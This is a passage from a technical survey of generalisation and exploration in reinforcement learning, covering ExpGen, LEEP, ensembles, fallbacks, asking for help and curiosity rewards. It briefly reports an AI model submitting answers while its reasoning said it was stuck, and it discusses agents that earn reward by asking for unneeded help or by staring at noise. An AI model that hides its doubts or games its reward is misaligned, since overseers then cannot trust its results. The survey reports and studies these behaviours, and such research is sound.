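The exploring policy had the smaller relative gap in every Procgen game except Ninja.

Their explanation is that the task reward strongly pushes the agent towards one specific behaviour in each level, which it can memorise, whereas exploration is more varied and so harder to memorise. They also argue from information theory that a policy generalises better the less it depends on the details of its training data, and that a policy trained only to explore contains no information about where the rewards were. Such a policy could still have memorised where the walls were, and they do not explain why it seems to cope with new layouts as well.

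The percentages probably overstate the contrast. In a later search over settings on Maze, the exploring policy's gap was 7.7% with the setting ExpGen uses, and between 12.7% and 19.7% with the others. Mistakes also affect the two rewards differently. An explorer that misses one corridor loses a small part of its return, while an agent looking for the cheese can lose all of it by repeatedly taking one wrong turn. Because the exploration reward is a logarithm, measuring pixel brightness on another scale would add a constant to the reward at every step and change the percentage. ExpGen's success on Heist and Maze is better evidence because it is measured by the task's own score.

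Hiding information from an agent does not make it explore. Zisselman and colleagues trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes, with the walls and goal hidden. Instead of learning to search, the agent learned to recognise each training maze from the results of its moves, then follow the route it remembered. It solved 85% of the training mazes but did no better than a random policy on new ones.

People who play with a hidden layout can't rely on memorised levels, because they haven't played the same ones thousands of times. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), human players of Maze and Heist saw only their immediate surroundings, so they had to explore. Policies trained to imitate them generalised better than policies trained on players who saw the whole level. Blindfolded players take more steps per level, which gives the imitator more data, so the experiment also included a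 policy trained on enough full-view demonstrations to match the total number of steps. The result fits ExpGen's. When the best route differs between levels, learning to search helps more on a new level than learning to go straight to the goal.

### Dodgeball and the limits of exploring

ExpGen scored 2.9 on Dodgeball, where the maximum is 19. None of the methods that Zisselman and colleagues compared did well. The best scored 4.2, and it alters the training images so that the agent learns to ignore such changes. They do not know whether combining exploration with another method would help, or whether Dodgeball needs a completely different approach.

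Dodgeball is probably hard for ExpGen partly because a mistake can end the episode, so an uncertain agent may not get a second try. In Maze, a wrong turn only wastes time. Zisselman and colleagues raise the same concern about real applications, where an exploratory action could be disastrous. They suggest adding an ensemble that estimates how good each action is, so that the agent can avoid actions that the ensemble's members agree are dangerous. Poor learning is also part of the problem, since ExpGen scored just 5.8 on Dodgeball's training levels.

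In BigFish, the main obstacle seems to be that colours vary between levels without affecting what the player should do. An agent that has learned to ignore them has less to be unsure about. ExpGen raised PPO's score from 2.9 to 6.0, but IDAAC reached 18.5. In Maze the layout matters, so there is little to ignore, and IDAAC did no better than PPO. Zisselman and colleagues also built a version of ExpGen from IDAAC policies. It also scored 18.5 on BigFish, reached 7.8 on Maze and 7.2 on Heist, and was the strongest method they tested over the whole benchmark.

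### How much could randomness explain?

LEEP and ExpGen both make the agent's behaviour more varied on new levels. They might work simply because an agent that varies its actions gets stuck less often, whether or not it does so where it is unsure.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured how much depends on randomness in ordinary PPO agents. The experiment used 200 training levels, eight games and six agents per game, each trained for 8 million steps. Each agent played unseen levels in two ways: by sampling actions from its policy, and by always taking the most probable action, known as greedy play. A third player chose uniformly among the 15 actions. These are some of the average scores:

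| Game | Random player | Agent, sampled | Agent, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |

On Miner, the agents scored 5.1 times as much as the random player when they sampled their actions, but less than the random player when they played greedily. Keshari suggests that a greedy agent can repeat a failing sequence of moves forever, just as an agent can guess the wrong clothing label at every step, while a random player eventually reaches the goal by chance. Keshari also tested whether greedy play fails because several of the 15 actions do the same thing, which divides the best move's probability among them. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing did not help.

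Greedy play scored higher than sampling on FruitBot and BossFight, so making an agent more random does not always improve its generalisation. On Heist, the sampled agents were indistinguishable from the random player. Training for 25 million steps, with more games running in parallel, raised their score on the training levels to 6.94, but they still scored only 3.00 on new levels.

LEEP and ExpGen were probably compared with PPO agents that sampled their actions rather than acting greedily, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain their advantage. Ghosh and colleagues built LEEP on the code of an earlier method, PLR, which Keshari found samples actions during testing by default. ExpGen's policies also sample their actions, and its PPO baseline's score of 7.8 on Miner looks more like the scores of Keshari's sampled agents than those of the greedy ones. However, neither LEEP nor ExpGen was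 among the 12 codebases that Keshari checked, and Maze was not among the games.

A random player is still a useful reference for their results. Heist gives a reward of either 0 or 10, so the average score of about 3.2 for Keshari's random player means it solved about 32% of levels. LEEP's 45% is nearly double PPO's 24%, but only 13 percentage points above random play. ExpGen's 74% is far above all three. These scores come from different experiments, so small differences between them may not mean much.

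The most direct test of how much randomness helps is a variant of ExpGen that takes a random action, instead of an exploratory one, whenever the ensemble disagrees. On Maze it scored 6.2, while in the same comparison PPO scored 5.6, LEEP 6.6 and the full method 8.2. The ensemble with random actions therefore provides only 0.6 of ExpGen's 2.6-point gain over PPO, and the other 2.0 points depend on the exploration policy. Randomness could account for most of LEEP's gain, which was 1.0 point.

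A single policy trained on a mixture of the task reward and the exploration reward also did worse than ExpGen on Maze, although the best mixture beat PPO. This suggests that keeping the two policies separate helps, but it does not show whether the ensemble's disagreement is needed to decide when to switch between them. A fairer test would have the agent explore just as often but at arbitrary moments. If that agent did as well as ExpGen, the benefit would come from exploring, regardless of whether the ensemble disagreed. This is a real possibility on Maze, because a simple rule such as keeping to the right-hand wall already searches the maze well.

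ExpGen's signal is also an imperfect measure of epistemic uncertainty. Its members sample their actions, so even ten identical policies would often disagree at a junction where each policy gives two equally good routes a 50% probability each. Members also count as disagreeing when they choose different buttons for the same move. Keshari found that the 15 actions have between 4 and 11 distinct effects, depending on the game, and that 32% to 66% of the policies' entropy came from spreading probability over equivalent actions. This may be one reason ExpGen needs a different voting threshold for each game.

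### Ensembles that generalise without acting on doubt

An ensemble can improve generalisation even if the agent ignores disagreement between the ensemble's members. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues trained a teacher agent, then trained several new networks, the students, to copy it. The agent they tested follows the average of the students' outputs and doesn't explore or ask for help when the students disagree.

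They proved, for an idealised case, that the return such an ensemble loses compared with the best policy is at most a constant times

κA + B/√N

where N is the number of students and A and B do not depend on N. The number κ measures how poorly the training situations cover the test situations. More students shrink the second term, which comes from the accidents of each network's random starting weights. They leave the first term as it was, so no number of students can make up for poor coverage. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and test situations that are symmetric variants of the training ones, such as rotations.

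In a similar experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target from different sides. The student networks learned to copy the teacher with the arm's shoulder in four positions and were then tested on arbitrary positions. One student scored 0.78, the average of 10 scored 0.86 and the average of 100 scored 0.98, while all three scored 1.17 on the training positions. A single student trained on eight positions scored 1.11, so doubling the number of training positions helped more than averaging 100 students.

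Weltevrede and colleagues then used Four Rooms, a grid world whose layout breaks most of the proof's assumptions. The teacher scored 0.92 on training layouts and 0.74 on new ones. Ten students did significantly better than the teacher on new layouts when they had learned to copy it from a wide range of starting points, which took about 12% more environment steps than training the teacher alone. The extra starting points were in the same training layouts, so the students gained from seeing more of each one. The method has not been tested on Procgen, but the result agrees with LEEP's Maze experiment, where a plain ensemble with no penalty for disagreement beat PPO.

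## What an agent does when its confidence is low

When confidence is low, LEEP and ExpGen vary the agent's own actions, which is risky if a single mistake can be fatal. The agent can instead take a default action that its developers consider safe, such as braking, or hand control to a person or a stronger agent. It can also explore, as ExpGen does, to learn more about the situation before committing to a course of action.

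An agent's response to low confidence can help it generalise, which means doing the new task well, or abstain, which means avoiding a bad failure without doing the task. A delivery robot that stops at the top of an unfamiliar staircase has abstained successfully but has not delivered the parcel. Counting only crashes does not distinguish abstaining from generalising.

### What a fallback is worth

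Suppose that 80% of the robot's trips are familiar and 20% are unfamiliar. It completes 90% of the familiar trips and 40% of the unfamiliar ones, so its overall success rate is 80%. Its developers add a detector that catches 75% of unfamiliar trips and raises false alarms on 10% of familiar ones. After an alarm, the robot switches to a default policy that succeeds 60% of the time. The success rates become:

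- familiar trips: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%
- unfamiliar trips: 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%
- all trips: 0.8 × 87% + 0.2 × 55% = 80.6%

Success on unfamiliar trips rises by 15 percentage points, which adds 3.0 points to the overall rate. False alarms take back 2.4 of them. In general, the overall success rate changes by

u c (d − s_u) − (1 − u) f (s_f − d)

where u is the share of unfamiliar trips, c the share of those that the detector catches, f the false-alarm rate, and d the success rate of the default. The robot's own success rates are s_u on unfamiliar trips and s_f on familiar ones. With the numbers above, the default has to succeed at least 57.4% of the time to be worth having. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

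| Version of the example | Without fallback | With fallback |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Default succeeds 30% of the time | 80.0% | 73.7% |
| Detector catches 50%, with 2% false alarms | 80.0% | 81.5% |
| Only 5% of trips are unfamiliar | 87.5% | 85.4% |
| An expert who succeeds 90% of the time takes over | 80.0% | 87.5% |

How much an agent gains from acting on low confidence therefore depends on its fallback and its detector. In this example, a detector that misses half of the unfamiliar trips does better than one that misses a quarter, because it rarely interrupts a trip that was going well. With the original detector and fallback, using the fallback raises the success rate only when more than one trip in six is unfamiliar.

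Abstaining can be worthwhile even if it lowers the success rate. Suppose every failed trip is a crash and the default is to stop, which never causes a crash or delivers a parcel. The original detector then reduces crashes from 20% to 10.2% of trips, and deliveries from 80% to 66.8%. This is worthwhile if a crash costs more than about 1.35 times what a delivery earns.

### Braking and steering clear

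In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (2020), Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg trained a simulated car to cross intersections. The agent was an ensemble of ten networks with fixed random priors, and it chose among actions such as taking the right of way, giving way or following another car. An action's uncertainty was the standard deviation of the ten networks' value estimates divided by their mean. The agent could take only actions with an uncertainty below 0.2. If no action qualified, it braked at up to 10 m/s², twice the usual limit. In tests on situations similar to its training, 99% of the actions it chose had an uncertainty below about 0.15.

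The other vehicles had target speeds of 8 to 12 m/s in training. In the familiar test episodes, the braking rule prevented the few remaining collisions. Hoel and colleagues then raised the other vehicles' speed in steps to 20 m/s. The rule prevented most of the resulting collisions, and the car used the emergency brake in more episodes as the traffic got faster. In one episode without the rule, the agent expected to cross ahead of a vehicle approaching at 20 m/s, and the two collided.

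These are good results for abstaining, but they don't show that the agent generalised to faster traffic. An agent that generalised would judge the new speeds correctly and cross when there was a gap. For the faster traffic, the experiment measured collisions and use of the brake, but not how often the car reached the other side. Episodes ended after 20 seconds, so a car that braked and waited would count as a success by the collision measure.

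Dividing by the mean also makes the measure rise when the average value is low. A standard deviation of 0.1 gives an uncertainty of 0.11 if the average value is 0.9, but 0.5 if it is 0.2. The rule may therefore have caught some situations because the car was expected to do badly rather than because they were unfamiliar, which is still useful for avoiding crashes.

A hard switch to braking can be abrupt, and stopping is not always safe, for example on a motorway. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, instead made uncertainty one of the costs of an action. Their simulated vehicle had to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. For each of 11 possible movements, five networks with 20 dropout samples each predicted the probability of a collision. The vehicle chose the movement with the lowest

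200 × variance + 25 × mean + 2 × time to goal

Suppose one path has a mean collision probability of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and another has a mean of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Excluding time, the first path's penalty is 8 for variance plus 2.5 for mean collision probability, or 10.5, and the second's is 0.5 + 5 = 5.5. The vehicle takes the second path despite its higher mean, unless the detour is long. Early in training, the weight on variance was negative, so the agent sought out uncertain movements and learned about them before it began to avoid them.

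Lütjens and colleagues tested four kinds of novel fault in the vehicle's observations. The measured uncertainty averaged 0.36 in familiar conditions, 0.82 with added noise, 1.37 with the obstacle's velocity hidden, 1.93 with a fifth of the observations missing and 2.41 with the obstacle's position hidden. In three of the four novel conditions, the cautious agent had fewer collisions than an agent that ignored uncertainty. With missing observations, the two had about the same number, even though uncertainty was second highest there. The agent that ignored uncertainty did take longer to reach the goal in that condition.

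In another test, the vehicle had trained only with obstacles that cooperated in avoiding it, and its uncertainty did not rise significantly when it met some that did not. One possible explanation, according to Lütjens and colleagues, is that uncooperative obstacles were not novel to the network, since even cooperative ones move in straight lines at a distance. A penalty on uncertainty cannot make an agent careful around a danger that leaves its uncertainty low.

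### Switching to a default policy

In Rotman and colleagues' video-streaming experiment, adding a fallback reduced performance when nothing was wrong. A learned policy, Pensieve, chose the picture quality, and the fallback was a simple rule called Buffer-Based. The researchers trained an agent on each of six sets of network speeds, two recorded on mobile networks and four synthetic. When training and test data came from the same set, Pensieve did best on its own. Each version with a fallback did worse than Pensieve alone but better than the simple rule. The researchers regard this loss as necessary for safety.

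In the other 30 combinations, the training and test data were mismatched, and Pensieve usually did worse than the simple rule and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random. Switching on any of the three uncertainty signals improved Pensieve's mean, median and worst results. To compare the signals fairly, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three performed equally well in familiar conditions. Novelty detection then had the highest mean and minimum scores, while disagreement among value functions had the highest single score.

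Disagreement among policies did much worse, with a mean below that of random choice, probably because several different policies can all be good, so the ensemble's members disagree even in familiar conditions. With a threshold high enough to avoid flagging this harmless disagreement, the agent also misses real novelty.

The fallback helped because the simple rule was reliable on mismatched data and Pensieve was not. Bayesian Controller Fusion similarly benefited from a reliable hand-written controller. In both cases, people had already built something that worked in the new conditions, and the agent did better by recognising when to use it.

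### Asking for help too late

A person or a stronger agent can be a better fallback than a fixed rule if the agent asks for help in time. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player runs and jumps towards a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in the test levels. Agents trained this way tend to run past the coin to the right-hand wall. This is goal misgeneralisation, which *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines as when an agent keeps its capabilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

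When the agent asked for help, an expert trained on the test levels chose its next action. The experiment used 1,000 levels and tested five measures of doubt based on the agent's action probabilities, such as their entropy. Asking for help always improved the score, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking equally often but at random moments worked significantly better. A separate anomaly detector that used the game image or the agent's internal features did about as well as asking at random.

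To measure what was possible, Trinh and colleagues then trained two policies directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Both beat every other method, and even the expert playing alone. The policy that saw the game image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that saw only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. This suggests that the features contained almost no information about the coin.

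The agent's training data was consistent with two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand side, and more levels of the same kind could not have distinguished between them. An agent that knew this would have asked which goal to pursue as soon as it saw a coin in the wrong place. But an agent that ignores the coin has no reason to become less confident when the coin moves. An ensemble would probably not have helped much if all its members had learned to run right.

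### Learning when to ask

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench to test this problem more widely. At every step, the agent decides whether to act or let an expert act. It does not interact with the expert during training. Each step under the expert's control subtracts αR̄ from the agent's reward, where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α is between 0 and 1. For example, if the expert gets a total reward of 10 in 100 steps, R̄ is 0.1, and an agent that leaves every step to the expert ends with 5 at α = 0.5 and 0 at α = 1. The final score combines results over several values of α because the burden of getting help varies in practice.

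The experiments compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including 11 Procgen games and five robot tasks. No method came first in more than three environments. This count somewhat overstates how inconsistent the results were, since many of the methods were close variants that could split first places between them. Still, asking at random at a well-chosen frequency was among the strongest methods. Simple measures of the novice's confidence beat the anomaly detector in ten environments.

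Asking the expert at random is a strong baseline because a good expert helps at almost any moment. In the delivery example, the detector sends 23% of trips to the expert and reaches 87.5%. Sending a random 23% would reach 82.3%, compared with 80% for the robot alone. To show that its timing helps, a detector has to beat the random baseline, not just the 80%.

Danesh and colleagues also trained policies with access to the expert and the test environments. Including these policies as candidates improved results substantially in ten environments, so better timing of help was possible. In 15 of the 19 environments, these policies did better when they saw the environment directly than when they had only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. An agent trained only to act alone apparently learns little usable information about when it needs help.

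Asking a person for help does not always work. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a tunnel-exploring robot to consider both its own chances of progress and how useful a person's advice is likely to be. The robot can get stuck if it asks too rarely, but frequent requests tire the operator, who may then start to ignore them. The training data came from 134 simulated missions, and the reward included a bonus when a person's help led to progress and a penalty when it did not. In simulation and in a study with a physical robot, the learned policy explored more efficiently and made fewer unnecessary requests. It helped novice operators more and did not make experts perform worse.

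The robot earned at least 6 if a person answered its request and any progress followed, but only 1 for a step of unaided progress. With a responsive operator, it could therefore collect more reward by asking for help it did not need, so the drop in unnecessary requests is encouraging.

### Language models as askers and helpers

Language-model agents often guess when they should ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. An agent could recover each fact by asking a simulated person the right question. Four leading models from early 2026 solved 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to ask for the missing facts. GPT-5.3-Codex recovered 14% of the missing facts in the database tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 61%.

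In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

The same researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model to ask questions. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward that depended on the share of missing facts it recovered. Even without the final reward, asking a question raised the expected reward if the question had more than a 25% chance of being relevant. After training, the model asked better questions and solved a larger share of tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa. But every task had missing information, so the experiment cannot show whether the model would refrain from asking when it already had all it needed.

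An agent can also ask a language model for help. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) let a game agent consult one whenever its uncertainty, measured with dropout, passed a threshold. The agent had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. The language model did not meaningfully improve the agent's performance on maps of the size it was trained on. On 4-by-4 maps, an agent trained on 8-by-8 maps scored 0 alone and 0.95 with help from a model of 32 or 72 billion parameters. It scored 0.07 with a 14-billion-parameter model and 0 with a 7-billion-parameter one.

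On the new map sizes, the agent consulted its helper at every step. The results are therefore strong evidence that the helper's quality matters, but they do not show that asking selectively was better than always asking.

### Investigating and recovering

An agent without a helper or a good default can try to make its situation more familiar. *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a simulated car that had trained on empty roads and then met obstacles such as a parked car or a vending machine. The novelty signal was an autoencoder's reconstruction error. When the error was about to pass a threshold, an emergency system took control for 30 steps, or less than two seconds. It tried combinations of steering, throttle and brake, modelled how each affected the error, and increasingly chose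 those that slowed the error's rise.

Across nine scenarios at 20 km/h, the car avoided the obstacle in 71% of runs, compared with 24% when it took random actions and 0% when it simply drove on. At 30 km/h, with the system triggered by hand, it avoided the obstacle in 69% of runs, compared with 25% for random actions and 0% for driving on.

The comparison leaves out braking, the most obvious alternative. A car braking at 5 m/s² stops in 3.1 metres from 20 km/h and in 6.9 metres from 30 km/h. The system detected obstacles about 8 metres away on average, so plain braking might have avoided most of the collisions. Reducing the error is also an imperfect aim. In some runs the error fell sharply because the car had turned and the obstacle was out of view. That was safe in these scenarios, but a robot with a movable camera could reduce the error in the same way by pointing the camera away from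 the obstacle.

Recent work on robots combines several responses to low confidence. *ForkCast* (2026) describes a robot that chooses between continuing, moving its camera, which helps if something is hiding the target, and correcting its arm, which is more useful if the target has moved. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) steers a robot back towards familiar states after a failure, because the robot's policy may still have the necessary skills but give unreliable actions in unfamiliar states. In *ReCoVLA* (2026), a robot had to handle substitute objects, such as a tomato in place of a pumpkin. Adding a recovery method improved its generalisation, raising the share of tasks it completed from 10.0% to 53.3%.

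A robot can also learn to deal with what is new to it. In *Learning to Bridge the Gap*, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated robot a planner whose model covered walking down a corridor and switching on a light, but not doors. When a plan failed at a door, the robot started reinforcement learning from that point. One of its actions returned control to the planner, so it had to learn only how to open the door. In three simulated environments, this took less experience than the alternatives, including learning the whole task from scratch. The robot could then get through corridors with more doors than it had trained on. But learning this took repeated attempts, and Li and colleagues did not address environments where some of those attempts would be dangerous.

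## Rewarding surprise, and why random noise attracts it

Li and colleagues' robot had a planner to bring it to the door it needed to learn about, but an agent without a planner may never get near anything worth learning. In one 3D maze based on the video game Doom, the goal was at least 270 steps from the start, and the agent received no reward before reaching it. A standard agent that explored by random actions never learned to solve the maze. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) got an agent to solve it every time by adding a reward for the agent's prediction errors.

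Prediction error is a useful reward when task reward is rare, because the agent can compute it at every step. The error tends to be large where the agent's model has had little experience, so rewarding it encourages the agent to explore what it has not yet learned. As the model improves, the error shrinks, and the agent has less incentive to stay in familiar situations.

### Curiosity and boredom

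*A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposed rewarding a controller whenever its world model's predictions were wrong. The controller would seek out situations that the model predicted badly. As the model learned from them, the reward would disappear, and the controller would get "bored" and turn to something else.

Schmidhuber soon noticed a flaw in rewarding prediction error. According to *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), a controller in a partly random environment will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable, because its model keeps making errors there without improving. He proposed rewarding the model's improvement instead. Many later researchers still rewarded the error, which is much easier to compute.

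### The intrinsic curiosity module

Predicting every pixel of the next image is a poor basis for curiosity. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which an agent can neither predict nor affect, and which do not affect the agent. Their intrinsic curiosity module tries to leave such things out of the prediction:

1. An encoder network turns each image s into a list of 288 numbers, its features φ(s).
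2. An inverse model takes the features of two successive images and predicts which action the agent took between them. Its errors also train the encoder.
3. A forward model predicts the features of the next image from the current features and the action.
4. The agent receives the forward model's error as an intrinsic reward:

rₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ̂ is the prediction and η sets the size of the reward. The training objective does not require the encoder to record the leaves, because they do not help the inverse model identify the action.

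When the start was 350 steps from the goal, the agent with this module learned to reach it in two of three runs, but a version that predicted pixels never did. In another test, with white noise filling 40% of the image, the module's agent still solved the 270-step maze perfectly, while the pixel version did much worse than it had without noise. Pathak and colleagues also tried replacing the curiosity reward with random numbers, and those agents never reached the goal, so the module must have done more than make the agent's behavior more varied.

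Without any reward from the game, an agent learned to get through more than 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying early limited how much of the game it could see. It never got past a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross, so it never received any reward for what lay beyond.

### Playing games for surprise alone

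Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 54 environments using only the surprisal of the next observation's features:

rₜ = −log p(φ(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ)

If the model predicts a normal distribution with a fixed variance, the surprise reward is the squared prediction error, apart from a scaling factor and a constant. Agents that used the inverse model's features scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents that used features from an untrained random network did so in 70%. In Mario, an agent that learned from 2,048 copies of the game at once, instead of the usual 128, discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

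These agents received no signal that a game had ended. Death returned them to the start, which they could already predict well, so they learned to avoid dying. Burda and colleagues suggest that the curiosity reward often aligns with the score because designers build games to reward people for finding new things. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that the results may not carry over to environments that nobody designed to be interesting. Even in some Atari games, a curious agent did worse than a random one.

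### What surprisal pays for

Surprisal adds together two quantities that an explorer should treat differently. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that for an ideal Bayesian predictor

E[−log p(sₜ | hₜ)] = I(sₜ; θ | hₜ) + H(sₜ | hₜ, θ)

where hₜ is the history so far and θ stands for the unknown facts about how the environment works. The terms on the right are the expected information gain and the aleatoric entropy. This is the formula that separated the fair coin from the trick coin, now applied at every step of an agent's life.

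Suppose the delivery robot's reward is its surprisal in bits. One corridor has a screen that shows the result of a new fair coin flip each time the robot looks. Another has a door that is either permanently locked or permanently unlocked, with equal probability, and the robot can find out which by trying the handle.

| | First visit | Each later visit | Total after 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen: information + noise | 0 + 1 bit | 0 + 1 bit | 100 bits |
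| Door: information + noise | 1 + 0 bits | 0 + 0 bits | 1 bit |

The screen gives a hundred times as much reward as the door, although the robot learns nothing from it. The result hardly changes if the robot doesn't know at first that the coin is fair. If it initially treats every bias as equally likely, 100 flips of a fair coin give about 102.3 bits of reward on average, and only the extra 2.3 come from having to learn the bias. Rewarding squared error has the same defect. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every flip, however many flips the robot has seen.

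More unopened doors would not necessarily draw the robot away from the screen. If it needs five steps to reach each new door, exploring gives a reward of 0.2 bits per step, while standing at the screen gives 1. A patch of static with 1,000 independent black or white pixels would give 1,000 bits per look, more than almost anything useful could. This is called the noisy TV problem, and the reward itself causes it. A better world model does not solve it, because even a perfect model cannot predict the flips.

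Burda and colleagues point out that a deterministic environment can also look random to an agent that cannot see everything relevant or whose network is too simple to learn the rules. Its prediction errors may never go away, so the agent can get stuck on something that is too hard for it to predict.

### Agents in front of a television

Burda and colleagues built the thought experiment in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last one. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

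The television also affected agents with inverse-model features, even though Pathak and colleagues' agent had ignored white noise. This is probably because the agent now controlled the noise. To identify the last action as "change channel", the inverse model has to detect that the picture changed, so training favours an encoder that represents the screen. The module therefore filters out noise unrelated to the agent's actions, but not noise that the agent can trigger.

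*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested agents in a grid world with and without an action that filled about half of the next observation with random values. When the action was unavailable, an agent rewarded for prediction error visited more states than an agent with no intrinsic reward. Adding the action greatly reduced the number of states that the prediction-error agent visited.

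Rewarding surprisal can even produce a policy that does worse than choosing at random. Elmoznino and colleagues trained policies to gather data about an unknown function by measuring it at points of their choice. Measurements were much noisier in some regions than in others, in a checkerboard pattern. As training went on, the policy trained on surprisal collected more reward, but its data became less useful for estimating the function, and it ended up significantly worse than a random policy.

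They found the same in Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a secret code of coloured pegs and learns how many pegs were right. In the ordinary game, the surprisal policy was close to optimal. In a noisy version, any peg of one particular colour in a guess changed to a random colour before scoring, and the policy did worse than random guessing. This contrast fits the decomposition well, because the second term is zero in the ordinary game, which makes surprisal and information gain equal.

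### Random network distillation

One way to keep random outcomes out of the reward is to give the agent a prediction problem that has no random outcomes. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, did this as follows:

1. Create a target network f with random weights and never train it.
2. Train a second network, the predictor f̂, to match the target's output on the observations the agent collects.
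3. Reward the agent with the remaining error on each new observation x:

r(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's output depends only on the current observation, so there is no randomness between the predictor's input and the output it must predict. The predictor can also have the same architecture as the target, which ensures that some setting of its weights matches the target exactly. The remaining error comes mostly from lack of data, although training can still fail to find that setting. The method is closely related to Osband and colleagues' fixed prior networks. When every reward is 0, their trainable networks learn to cancel a fixed random network, which amounts to copying it with the sign reversed.

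For comparison, the researchers ran a version in which the predictor estimated the random features of the next observation from the current observation and the action. The table gives average final scores on six Atari games with rare rewards. The PPO agent had no curiosity reward.

| Game | Random network distillation | Next-step prediction error | PPO | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
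| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The 2018 result on Montezuma's Revenge was the first to exceed average human performance without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. Curiosity made little difference on Gravitar and Solaris, and none of the methods worked on Pitfall!.

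The agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next step scored 400 on Montezuma's Revenge because it had found an unintended "noisy TV", a source of randomness that kept producing reward. The experiment used "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action at random. An agent standing at the edge of a room therefore could not know whether its next step would take it into the next one. The two rooms look completely different, so the prediction error was large, and the agent went back and forth between them. Sticky actions are a common way to stop agents from memorising a game, so the problem arose under ordinary test conditions.

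Burda and colleagues also found that once their agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or passing between laser gates. They suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. A reward for rarity does not distinguish states that are rare because they are undiscovered from those that are rare because they are deadly, which would matter a good deal outside a game.

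Random network distillation gives its predictor a fixed answer to learn for each observation, but the observations themselves can still be random. Its reward for watching the coin-flip screen would soon fade, because that screen shows only two pictures. But a screen of 10 by 10 random black or white pixels can show 2¹⁰⁰ pictures, or about 10³⁰, so practically every one is new. The predictor may learn to handle static in general, but it has to do so without seeing the same picture twice. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested agents in a 3D maze with a noisy television that they could watch at any time. Random network distillation gave a higher intrinsic reward for watching television than for any of the other moments compared, and it did no better in the maze than PPO with no intrinsic reward.

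### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Language models that learn from graded answers have an exploration problem too. They tend to settle early on a few ways of answering and stop trying others. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (curiosity-driven exploration), add a bonus for answers that the model itself finds improbable. For an answer o of T tokens to a question q, the bonus is based on the average surprisal per token:

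B = −(1/T) Σₜ log π(oₜ | q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

This is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity. A model could earn it by writing nonsense, so Dai and colleagues cap it against the task reward r:

total reward = r + ω min(|r|/κ, αB)

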